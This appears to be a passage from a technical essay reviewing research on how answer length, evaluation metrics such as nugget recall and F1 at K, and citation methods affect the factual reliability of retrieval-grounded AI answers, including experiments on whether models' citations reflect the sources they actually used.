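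To test whether errors increase because the model runs out of well-known facts, Zhao and colleagues kept the total length at about 400 words. The model either wrote about one topic, such as early life, or divided the words equally between two. The researchers then combined the answers so that both versions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Precision was 88.3% when the model divided the words between early life and career, and 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on each. For early life and personal life, the figures were 85.4% and 82.5%. Accuracy therefore seems to depend much more on how much the model has to write about one topic than on the total length.

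Two biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru illustrate this. The 100-word version states that he later became acting Chief Justice of the Jammu and Kashmir High Court. The 200-word version adds, incorrectly, that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009.

The experiments give good reason to reject the first two causes, at least for GPT-4o. The evidence for the third is less direct, because nobody can inspect how well the model knows each fact. The checker, BAFE, could also produce part of the pattern. As a biography goes into more detail about someone's childhood, Wikipedia and the five search results are less likely to mention those details, so BAFE may count more true claims as errors. Zhao and colleagues compared BAFE's judgments with people's on ordinary biographies, but did not compare them separately for short and long ones.

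The larger limitation in applying these results to a retrieval-grounded system is that GPT-4o wrote the biographies from memory. An obscure fact is hard to remember, but a model can copy it from a retrieved passage as easily as a famous one. With enough good passages, a long answer could in principle be as precise as a short one. But the three handbook passages contain only a few facts about parental leave and contractors, so a model that has to write 500 words from them must repeat itself, add irrelevant rules or supply something from training. This suggests that precision falls when the requested answer is longer than the passages can fill, but Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

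### The same facts in short and long answers

Longer biographies contain different facts from shorter ones, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't show whether a model also gets the same fact wrong more often in a long answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, using 3,000 questions about 600 Wikipedia topics. They asked each question alone, and then all five on a topic together. For the Punic Wars, a model might have to give the dates of the first war, the total length of the wars, the two powers that fought them, the Carthaginian general and the animals he brought to Italy.

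They tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, which again answered from memory. All but the two smallest were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

The scoring partly explains why this effect of length looks much larger than the one Zhao and colleagues measured. The judge model was instructed to give zero points for any fact the long answer didn't address, so a model that answered three questions correctly and then stopped would score the same as one that made up the last two answers. The fifth question may also have been harder than the first, since the model that wrote the questions also set their order. The results show that small models answer fewer questions correctly when they receive several at once, but not that they make more false claims.

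Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report that the next fact was correct 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. They take this as a sign that errors lead to further errors. The model's familiarity with each topic could also explain the pattern, since half of the topics were among the most viewed on Wikipedia and half among the least viewed. A model that knows a famous topic will probably get the fifth fact right as well as the first four, even if one answer doesn't influence the next. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether mistakes spread, because they falsified the first sentence and kept the subject the same.

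### Changing the length when the model has passages

Levy and colleagues ran a small experiment on answer length with retrieved passages. They gave a model 50 questions from three standard sets, using the same passages for each question under three instructions. One asked for a single short sentence, one asked only for an answer based on the context, and one asked for a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 scored the share of claims that the passages supported. The last column adjusts the scores statistically for length.

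| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Supported share | Share adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Based on the context | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Before the adjustment, both shorter kinds of answer scored much better than the detailed one. The instruction that didn't mention length scored best, so limiting answers to one sentence brought no further gain. If the number of claims is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, the detailed answers contained about five times as many supported claims as the one-sentence answers, but more than twelve times as many unsupported ones.

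The fall was steepest for the questions from SQuAD, where the right answer is usually a short phrase from one passage. Detailed answers to these questions scored only 0.539. For the other two sets, which require combining facts from several passages, the link between length and support was weaker and could be due to chance. This pattern fits the idea that precision falls when a model runs out of relevant evidence. A question like "What did Bedau live in to prevent it from being cut down?" can be answered in a few words, and the passages may offer little else that is relevant. But the sample is small, and nobody measured how much usable evidence was available for each question.

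### Whether to adjust for length

Levy and colleagues adjusted for length by fitting a line to all 150 answers that predicted support from the logarithm of length. They subtracted the predicted score from each answer's actual score and added back the overall average. After this adjustment, the order reverses and the detailed answers rank first. They conclude that detailed answers make more supported claims "per unit of attempted content", and that short answers seemed better only because they contain fewer claims to check.

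The score is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so the number of claims can't by itself explain why the unadjusted average is 82% for one-sentence answers and 64% for detailed ones. If every claim has an 82% chance of being supported, the average score is 82% whether an answer has four claims or forty. Having fewer claims makes a perfect score more likely, but it doesn't raise the average.

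Adjusting for length also removes part of the effect the experiment set out to measure, because the instruction to answer in detail affects support largely by making answers longer. If a designer chooses that instruction, readers get answers of about 249 tokens and see every unsupported claim in them.

A single line also describes the three groups poorly. Among the detailed answers, longer ones had clearly less support (a correlation of −0.46), but length made almost no difference in the other two groups (about −0.06 in both). The adjustment still lowers the scores of the one-sentence answers by 0.109 for being short. In effect, it estimates how they would have scored at a length that few of them could have reached.

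Adjusting for length makes more sense when length is incidental to the comparison. Suppose a company tests two search methods, and one happens to produce longer answers. The company can set the length separately, so it may want to know which method gives better support at the same length. Even then, rerunning the test with the same length limit for both methods would be more convincing than relying on a fitted line.

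Another comparison by Levy and colleagues suggests that the wording of the instruction matters as well as the length of the answer. They tested a one-sentence prompt against one that asked the model to cite a passage for every claim and to state when the passages were insufficient. They say the second prompt produced longer answers with more claims, yet support rose from 0.613 to 0.774 on the same questions. They attribute this rise to the larger number of claims, but they also use the number of claims to explain the lower scores of the detailed answers, and it can't explain both. More likely, an instruction to add detail encourages a model to go beyond its passages, while an instruction to cite every claim keeps it closer to them. The second prompt also allowed the model to decline, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the citations.

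## Choosing how long an answer should be

Longer answers tend to contain more errors, but a short answer may leave out something the reader needed. Each extra claim also takes the reader time to read and, if the matter is important, to check.

The scoring rule for whole questions also applies to single claims. Suppose a right claim gains the reader v points, a wrong one loses c times as many, and the effort of reading and checking it subtracts t points either way. The claim is worth including if its chance of being right is above (c + t/v)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and t = 0.1, a claim worth 1 point needs a 77.5% chance of being right, and a claim worth 0.2 points needs 87.5%. A claim worth less than 0.1 points isn't worth including even if it is certain. The value v should include the harm of leaving the claim out, so an exception to a rule may be worth as much as the rule.

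Nobody can measure these values exactly for every claim, so evaluators instead list the facts a good answer should contain and count how many of them the actual answer includes.

### Nugget recall

The facts on such a list are called nuggets, and the share of them that an answer contains is its nugget recall. The method dates from 2003 and comes from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated it with GPT-4o in three steps:

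1. The model reads the documents that are relevant to the question and builds a list of up to 30 facts, each 1 to 12 words long.
2. It labels each fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The 20 most important facts stay on the list.
3. As a judge, the model compares the list with an answer and decides whether the answer contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The wording doesn't have to match.

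One test question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. These are five of its nuggets, with the verdicts on one answer:

| Nugget | Label | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
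| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

The main score counts only vital nuggets that the answer fully contains, which gives 2 of 4 here. A second score counts all nuggets equally and gives 2 of 5.

The automatic scores rank systems much as people do, but they are less reliable for single questions. Pradeep and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The overall automatic ranking agreed at 0.887 with the ranking produced when NIST's assessors edited the nuggets and matched them to answers by hand. On individual questions, agreement averaged only 0.490, and it rose to 0.662 when the model matched nuggets that people had edited. Editing a draft list of nuggets took an assessor about an hour per question, and writing one from scratch took about two and a half hours.

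The judge model was also stricter than the assessors. It marked 27.2% of the edited nuggets as fully present, while the assessors marked 35.6% of the same nuggets that way.

Lists drawn from documents also tend to leave out what the documents don't say, which matters for systems that should sometimes decline. A model that extracts facts from the three handbook passages will list what they contain, but is unlikely to list that they give no figure for contractors. An evaluator would probably have to add that nugget by hand.

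### Combining precision and recall

An answer can score well on nugget recall by including everything, or on factual precision by including only the safest claim. A common compromise is F1 at K, where K is the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, define it as 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the fraction of the answer's claims that are supported, and recall R is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The score is high only if both precision and recall are high.

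Suppose answer A has 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B has 40 claims, 34 of them supported.

| | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1 at K = 20 | Recall at K = 9 | F1 at K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Answer B | 0.85 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |

A scores slightly higher than B at K = 9. B scores higher at K = 10, where A scores 0.90, and much higher at K = 20. The answers are the same at every K, with one unsupported claim in A and six in B.

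K also determines how much the score rewards guessing. Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(K + n), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. Answer A scores 0.60 at K = 20, so adding any claim with more than a 30% chance of being right would raise its expected score. A penalty of about c = 0.43 would set the same threshold, which is far more lenient than most companies would want. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and more claims help only if they are more likely to be right than the claims already there.

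The choice of K matters enough to need a good justification, but one widely used method set it to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle, because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. If the models in the group are wordy, K rises and the score rewards other models for being wordy. F1 at K also counts any supported claim, so an answer can reach K with trivia. A list of nuggets avoids this by specifying which facts an answer should include, though someone has to make a list for every question.

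### Length in the TREC evaluation

TREC's yearly test of retrieval-grounded systems limits the length of answers and checks them against lists of required facts, called nuggets. The TREC RAG Track (2025) capped answers at 400 words, and the 2026 edition raised the cap to 1,024. In 2026, systems wrote cited reports in response to 119 requests, using a collection of about 553 million web documents. People compared some of the reports in pairs, and a judge model checked them against the nuggets.

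Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* that, across the seven systems they entered, longer answers to the same topic tended to cover more of the list. The average correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 in the first batch of topics, where people had written the lists, and 0.72 in the second batch when a model had written them. They warn that the systems differed in more than length, so these figures don't show that writing more improves coverage. They suspect that the fully automatic scoring favours long answers, because it doesn't penalise verbosity.

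Scores on the same 25 topics partly support this suspicion. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the Yale system in the last row of the table. Each score is the share of all nuggets that the answers fully contained.

| System | Average words | Nuggets written by people | Nuggets written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| sol-research-first | 937 | 0.702 | 0.560 |
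| brief-hybrid | 834 | 0.723 | 0.565 |
| owa-glm5 | 754 | 0.605 | 0.243 |
| facets | 613 | 0.642 | 0.333 |
| facetrag | 389 | 0.481 | 0.110 |
| Yale system | 996 | 0.481 | 0.062 |

Brief-hybrid wrote more than twice as much as facetrag. It scored 1.5 times as high when people wrote the nuggets and five times as high when a model wrote them. The choice of nugget list can therefore greatly change the measured gap between two systems.

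The Yale system wrote the longest answers but covered no more than facetrag did. It extracted claims from the documents, turned each into a sentence, and placed the sentences in the order it had selected them. The documents the team's search retrieved scored 0.910 for coverage of the human-written nuggets, so the system probably lost most of the missing information when writing the answers. Irankhah and colleagues concede that the method can produce a list of facts with weak transitions and little synthesis.

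Coverage also did not predict which answers people preferred. In the first batch, assessors favoured owa-glm5 over sol-research-first on 13 of 17 topics, although it covered fewer of the required facts. On a question about school safety, owa-glm5 covered a third of the listed facts and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first covered five sixths and won six of 14.

The preferred reports averaged 805 words, compared with 951 for the others, and their sentences averaged 22 words, compared with 35. The preference was no stronger on topics where the reports differed more in length, so we can't conclude that people like shorter answers. In the second batch, where assessors listed the important facts before comparing the answers, the preference was reversed, though this could be due to chance.

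### Why longer legal answers scored better

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, a reference answer for each, and an average of 9.4 criteria that a correct answer must meet. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and every authority it cites is verified. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the time.

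The attorneys' answers averaged 536 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 2,320. At 240 words a minute, the attorneys' answers take about two minutes to read and Claude Sonnet 4.6's take nearly ten. Models that wrote more tended to pass more often, with a correlation of about 0.7. The only model that wrote less than the attorneys, GPT-5.4-mini, came last.

Drozdov and colleagues attribute this link to stronger models also happening to write more. Their main evidence is GPT-5.5, which came second with a pass rate of 40.0% and wrote only about 990 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than twice as much and passed 38.5% of the time. They also read the answers to the public sample questions and found that the extra words mostly went to headings, background, and undisputed legal points, while the attorneys simply stated the conclusion and the authorities behind it.

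This explanation is plausible, and the attorneys' answers show that 536 words are usually enough. But the scoring could also contribute to the link. An answer that includes more material has more chances to meet all nine or so criteria, and the only direct risk of adding material is a bad citation. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because of its sources. Asking the same model for short and long answers to the same questions would be a direct test.

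### Weighting facts by importance

Evaluators can reduce the reward for padding by giving important facts more weight. Jafari and colleagues have a judge model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's weight. If three facts have weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, an answer that contains only the first has an unweighted recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 57%.

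Their tests, on older and mostly small models, also suggest that choosing claims well can partly make up for a shorter answer. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list and covered 44.4% of the facts. GPT-4o-mini made only 5.2 claims per fact but covered 42.6%, and its precision was 38.6%, compared with 28.6% for Flash-Lite.

In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues at Meta (2026) divide the requirements for an answer into three levels of importance, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. Their test, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Some questions have many acceptable answers. If seven dishes use an ingredient, naming any two might satisfy the essential requirement, and naming more earns credit at the next level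 down. An answer can therefore get credit for being useful without listing all seven.

GAMUT also penalizes errors more than omissions. A correct fact earns 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5, a missing one 0 and a contradicted one −2, and the contradiction counts double when averaging. If two facts are equally important, an answer that gives one correctly and omits the other scores 0.5, while an answer that gives one correctly and contradicts the other scores −0.33.

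Even so, omissions were the main problem. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, omitted 29.2% of what the checks required and contradicted 4.1%. A company that shortens every answer to reduce errors could therefore increase omissions, which are more common. GAMUT does not penalize false statements about things not on its list, so an evaluator still needs to measure precision separately.

### Word limits and detail on request

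A word limit is the simplest control, and it gives readers a predictable amount to check. But systems may lengthen their answers to approach the limit. Zendel and colleagues' four entries built on GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 830 to 937 words under the 1,024-word cap, whatever the request. The limit should therefore depend on the type of question. Two sentences are enough for the contractor, while a legal question may need 500 words.

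A very low limit can make an answer leave out a condition that changes its meaning, such as the twelve months of service in the handbook's leave rule. Setting a minimum also makes sense, if only to catch accidents. In one of Zendel and colleagues' runs, a reviewing step prompted the model to add a citation to the first sentence of a 922-word report. The model returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the system submitted it as the whole report.

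A system can also give a short answer first and more detail on request. This suits users with different needs, since an employee may want a single figure and a payroll manager the full rule. If the system writes the detail only when asked, readers who don't ask never see any errors in it. The short answer must include any exception or gap that would change what the reader does, because many readers will stop there.

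### Dropping claims the model is unsure of

A system can also decide claim by claim, which applies abstention within an answer instead of to the whole question. Luo and colleagues train models to do this. They build the training examples in four steps:

1. A model reasons about a question and writes a long answer.
2. A checker splits each step of the reasoning into claims and searches for evidence. The share of supported claims is the step's score.
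3. Steps that score above a cut-off get the label "reliable", and the others get "unreliable".
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps, removing or toning down the rest and adding nothing new.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model then trains on about 5,000 examples, each with labelled reasoning followed by the trimmed answer. After training, it writes the labels itself, without a checker. It can still explore doubtful ideas in its reasoning, but it should leave them out of the answer.

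The table gives average scores on five sets of questions, using F1 at K as a percentage:

| Model | Before training | Declining whole questions | Dropping single claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Declining whole questions scores so badly partly because the measure gives a refusal zero, the same as an answer with no supported claims. The comparison with the original models is fairer, with gains of 3.5 to 10.3 points. For the Qwen3 models, the final answers were also 56% to 63% shorter. Since F1 at K gives no credit for recall beyond K facts, it doesn't measure whether readers would have missed some of what was left out.

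The labels seem to control what the model writes. Answers grew longer when Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", and shorter when they made the opposite change.

The method also helped when models received retrieved evidence, though usually less. On two of the question sets, it raised Qwen3 14B's average from 57.1 to 65.7 without retrieval and from 84.7 to 87.4 with it. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.7 points without retrieval and 9.6 with it. For all three models, adding retrieval improved the score more than the training did, which is a reason for a company to improve its search before training the model.

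### Making a claim less specific

Deleting a doubtful claim can discard reliable information along with the doubtful detail. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, instead replace the claim with a vaguer one. A system might, for example, give a season instead of an exact date. Their method splits an answer into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For a claim below the cut-off, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does. The model then joins the results into a readable text.

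Goren and colleagues measure how much information a vaguer claim preserves by counting how many people in the Wikidata database fit each version. "Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.4 million people and scores 0.39 on their scale, while "born in England" fits 135,340 and scores 0.28. The vaguer claim therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim would keep none.

They tested five models and compared the error rates of the two approaches across different amounts of retained information. Compared with deletion, making claims vaguer reduced the average error by 20.7% for biographies and by 13.2% for questions on other topics. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. A developer can also aim for a particular error rate by using a set of checked answers to choose the cut-off. In the tests, the actual rate was usually close to the target.

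These models wrote from memory, and the method works less well for a retrieval-grounded system when exact terms matter. If the handbook gives 60 days, "about two months" is a worse answer. Leaving out detail can also make a claim stronger, not safer. If the rule requires twelve months of service, "Employees get 60 days of leave" wrongly includes newer employees. A system should therefore make a doubtful fact less precise but keep the conditions attached to it.

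Both methods can also hide the fact that information is missing. If a model drops an invented figure for contractors but keeps the supported sentences around it, what remains is the long, misleading answer about employees' leave. If the dropped claim was what the user asked for, the system has to state that it is missing.

The honest reply to the contractor does this in two sentences, stating that the passages give no figure and pointing to the individual agreements. Below it, the system could offer the rule for employees and the procedure for requesting leave. Here is how this short answer compares with the long one on a list that an evaluator might write:

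| Fact | Label | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages give no figure for contractors | Vital | Yes | No |
| Individual agreements cover other terms | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| Employees get 60 days after twelve months | Okay | No | Yes |
| Contractors follow the same rules on safety, data and conduct | Okay | No | Yes |
| Requests go to the People team eight weeks ahead | Okay | No | Yes |

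The short answer contains both vital facts, while the long one contains only one. If all five facts count equally, however, the long answer scores 80% and the short one 40%. If the evaluator had listed only facts from the passages, the first row would be missing and the two answers would tie on vital facts.

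## Attaching citations, and whether they show where a claim came from

The honest reply to the contractor cites passage B. A system can produce such a citation in several ways, which differ in cost, in how many claims get a source, and in what the citation shows about where a claim came from.

### Ways to produce a citation

The simplest way to attach citations is to number the passages in the prompt and have the model write the passage's number with each sentence. This takes a single pass, but it depends on the model following the format (*C²-Cite*, 2026). In Khan and Bhuyan's experiments, the model broke the rule of one citation per sentence in 10% of its answers to one set of questions and 30% to another.

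A system can instead look for sources after the model finishes the answer. In *MedCite* (2025), a model answers a medical question without citations, and a search program then retrieves a few papers for each statement, using PubMed, a database of medical research. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes a system called RARR that also edits statements its sources don't support, changing as little of the text as it can. Adding citations afterward works on any model's output, but it needs extra searching and computation.

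Other systems choose the evidence before they write. Cohere's Command R+, a model built for retrieval, comes close. According to Wallat and colleagues, it first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes the answer without citations, then rewrites it with them. A stricter design would give the model only the selected sentences. The model then couldn't use the other passages, but it would also lose any evidence the selection missed, and it could still draw on its training.

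Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes how software can also return the exact words cited for a claim. The developer sends the documents with the question, and the software splits them into sentences. The model writes its citations in a compact internal format, which the software converts into quoted text and a location. In one example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The software attaches the first sentence and its character positions, 0 to 20, to the word "green" in the answer. For a PDF, the location is a page number.

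The software copies the quotation, so the model can't misquote it, and the copied text doesn't count toward output tokens. Citations also can't point to documents that the developer didn't supply. Anthropic reports that the feature finds more sources, with fewer errors, than prompting the model to cite, but gives no figures. An exact quotation may still fail to support the claim, and some claims have no citation. In one example, a customer of an invented pet shop asks for a tracking number. The reply cites two sentences about tracking emails, but it has no citation for the statement that the customer's order probably hasn't shipped yet, because the model inferred it.

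*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards. Nearly all the tests used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table averages the results over four datasets for methods that use retrieved evidence. Correctness combines the share of the system's citations that are right with the share of all the right citations that it found. Coverage is the share of expected sources that appear in the response.

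| Method | Correctness | Coverage | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing | 0.38 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| While writing, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.38 | 0.57 | 11.9 |
| Afterwards | 0.34 | 0.74 | 7.0 |
| Afterwards, with repeated search and checking | 0.39 | 0.82 | 6.2 |

Citing afterwards covered more of the expected sources, with about the same correctness. It was slower than the simple one-pass method but faster than the one that reasoned first. These results are averages, and the methods differed widely on FEVER, a set of short claims to verify. On FEVER, the reasoning method scored 0.94 for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected sources, while repeated search scored 0.77 and covered 74%.

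Human checkers also found every claim properly backed more often when the model added citations after writing (78% of responses) than when it cited while writing (69%). Both approaches often produced citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection (37% and 41%).

Two odd results make the exact figures doubtful. Coverage is defined almost the same way as citation recall, yet the reasoning method scored 88% for recall on FEVER and 27% for coverage. On ALCE, a set of general questions, adding citations after writing the answer, without any search, scored 0.88 for correctness, more than twice the score of any other method. The study's evidence that a second pass finds more sources is stronger than its evidence that the sources are better.

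A second pass can also improve an answer's score by removing citations. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model write research reports and then tried several repairs, such as dropping unsupported claims or moving their citations. After the repairs, sources supported a larger share of the cited claims, but the reports cited fewer of the sources they should have. The product of the two measures was about 0.19 with or without repairs.

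### Citing a page, a passage or a sentence

A link to a whole page gives the reader all the context but leaves them to find the relevant part. A quoted sentence is quick to read but may not make sense alone. For example, the second sentence of passage B is "Their individual agreements cover all other terms." A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell whose agreements these are.

The size of the cited unit also affects how well models cite. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on complete documents divided into numbered pieces of 1 to 32 sentences. A judge model scored whether the cited pieces were relevant and whether together they supported each statement. The paper compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text.

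Pieces of four or eight sentences scored best in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the smallest pieces scored best in none. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with pieces of eight. Answer accuracy hardly changed. The best size also depended on the task. In one range, it was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports and four for questions that require combining facts from several documents.

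The scoring favours larger pieces, because a piece counts as relevant if any part of it is. Wang and colleagues reply that the support score, which doesn't depend on how the text is divided, usually fell with the largest pieces. That fall shows that larger pieces aren't always better, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from one sentence to eight is real. The statements cited at each size may also differ in difficulty. A model can cite a block of eight sentences with one mark but needs eight marks to cite them singly, and it may use that many mainly for claims that are hard to trace to a source.

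While labelling a sample, Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences. With citations of 16 or more sentences, their main work was finding the relevant part. A designer can avoid both problems by linking to a paragraph and highlighting the relevant sentence within it. The study didn't measure how long readers take to check a citation.

### Whether the cited source produced the claim

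Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation more exactly, as one to a document that was retrieved, supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it. A citation added afterwards might name the source the model used, but it isn't evidence that the model used it, because the search for a source began after the model had written the statement. Saxena and colleagues' measures don't capture this drawback of adding citations in a second pass. A citation that the model writes with the statement may be faithful, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

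To test such citations, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+ answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase for which the answer had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone gives no information, so a model that cites the altered passage for it is probably just matching words. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the first answer had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random passage.

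The researchers had altered the passages in a way that might attract a citation, so the 57% is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The 55% is even harder to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan, who repeated the experiment, point out that a model may cite a passage again simply because it cited it before.

They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and counted a case only if the same claim now cited the altered passage. When that passage was relevant but originally uncited, this happened for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further to search and answer correctly did no better, probably because that training didn't reward accurate citations. The rates are much lower than in the original experiment, but the reason is unclear because the model, the phrases and the counting all differ.

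Both experiments show that a few matching words can change which passage a model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read the answer in the right passage and then chosen the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since the words now appear there.

### Changing or removing the evidence

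In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a value in an answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims kept the original value. The rate tended to rise with size within the Qwen family, perhaps because larger models memorize more. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, even though no passage still contained that value.

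The rate of reliance on memory also depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. An absurd date makes the passage less credible, so small changes probably give a fairer estimate. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B's answer included the false date but also gave the original and flagged the source as doubtful. Its rate of reliance on memory is 13.3% if these cases count as using the passages and 20% if they are left out.

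The test can also miss reliance on memory. A model that changes its answer from "Berlin" to "Munich" after someone edits the passage may still have answered "Berlin" from memory the first time.

Removing passages works less well. Software can delete one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same sentence. Abbas and colleagues tested how well this method could tell claims drawn from memory apart from claims drawn from the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.54 to 0.67, perhaps because several passages often contain the same fact. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages scored 0.79 on average, but Abbas and colleagues consider even this too inaccurate for flagging individual citations.

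They also report that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at spotting claims that models made from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That tendency is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in normal use, but it doesn't explain this result. After the change, no passage contained the value in those claims, so a checker that compared dates properly would have caught them.

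### Who needs a faithful citation

A reader who only wants to verify a claim may not care whether the model took it from the cited passage. If passage A gives 60 working days, it confirms the figure wherever the model got it, just as a birth certificate confirms someone's date of birth even if you first heard the date from a friend. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce.

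The reply is strongest when the documents are authoritative, such as a company handbook. On the open web, a search for support may find a page that agrees with a false statement and miss others that disagree. A page's agreement is then weaker evidence that the statement is true. Looking for conflicting sources would address this problem, but knowing which page the model used wouldn't help much.

Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the system. Suppose the company cuts parental leave from 60 days to 50 and updates the handbook. A model that learned the old figure in training may keep answering 60 and cite the updated page. The team can test for this by changing the figure slightly in a copy of the handbook and asking again. When an answer is wrong, faithful citations also lead the team to the page that caused the error, which makes them less likely to correct an unrelated page.

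Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, it can be hard to judge whether a complex document supports a claim, so it matters more that the model actually used the document. But a model can misread a document it used, so the reader may still need an expert.

A statement that comes only from the model's memory, with no retrieved passage to support it, should have no citation, as *CiteEval* (2025) argues. The system can label it as general knowledge instead.

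### When agents pass notes to one another

A research agent can cite a page that it never opened. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about facts that had changed since their training. One model said that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. The model cited the company's website but had seen only the search results.

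In a controlled test of seven model set-ups, the cited page contradicted the answer 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain part of this gap, but access to the page clearly helps. One model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Chaganti also found that giving a small model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%.

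*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, traces errors that arise between agents by checking each agent's sentences against the material that agent received. A judge model makes four checks:

1. It finds the parts of the input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the agent made something up.
2. It sets aside any parts that had no citation. If the rest no longer supports the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
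3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent left them out.
4. It keeps only the parts whose citations the sentence repeats. If these don't support the sentence, its citations are incomplete.

The method traces an error in the final report by starting with the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent passed on its input correctly, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the input. For example, the subagent that condensed passage B to "contractors follow the same rules as employees" left out the list of subjects. An agent that repeated this note with its citation would pass every check, so the method would attribute the error to the subagent. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the checks matched the human labels 76% of the time.

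The study applied the method to three open-source research systems. Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of the items sampled. Agents that combined documents made many more. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agents that wrote notes from several sources made mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences.

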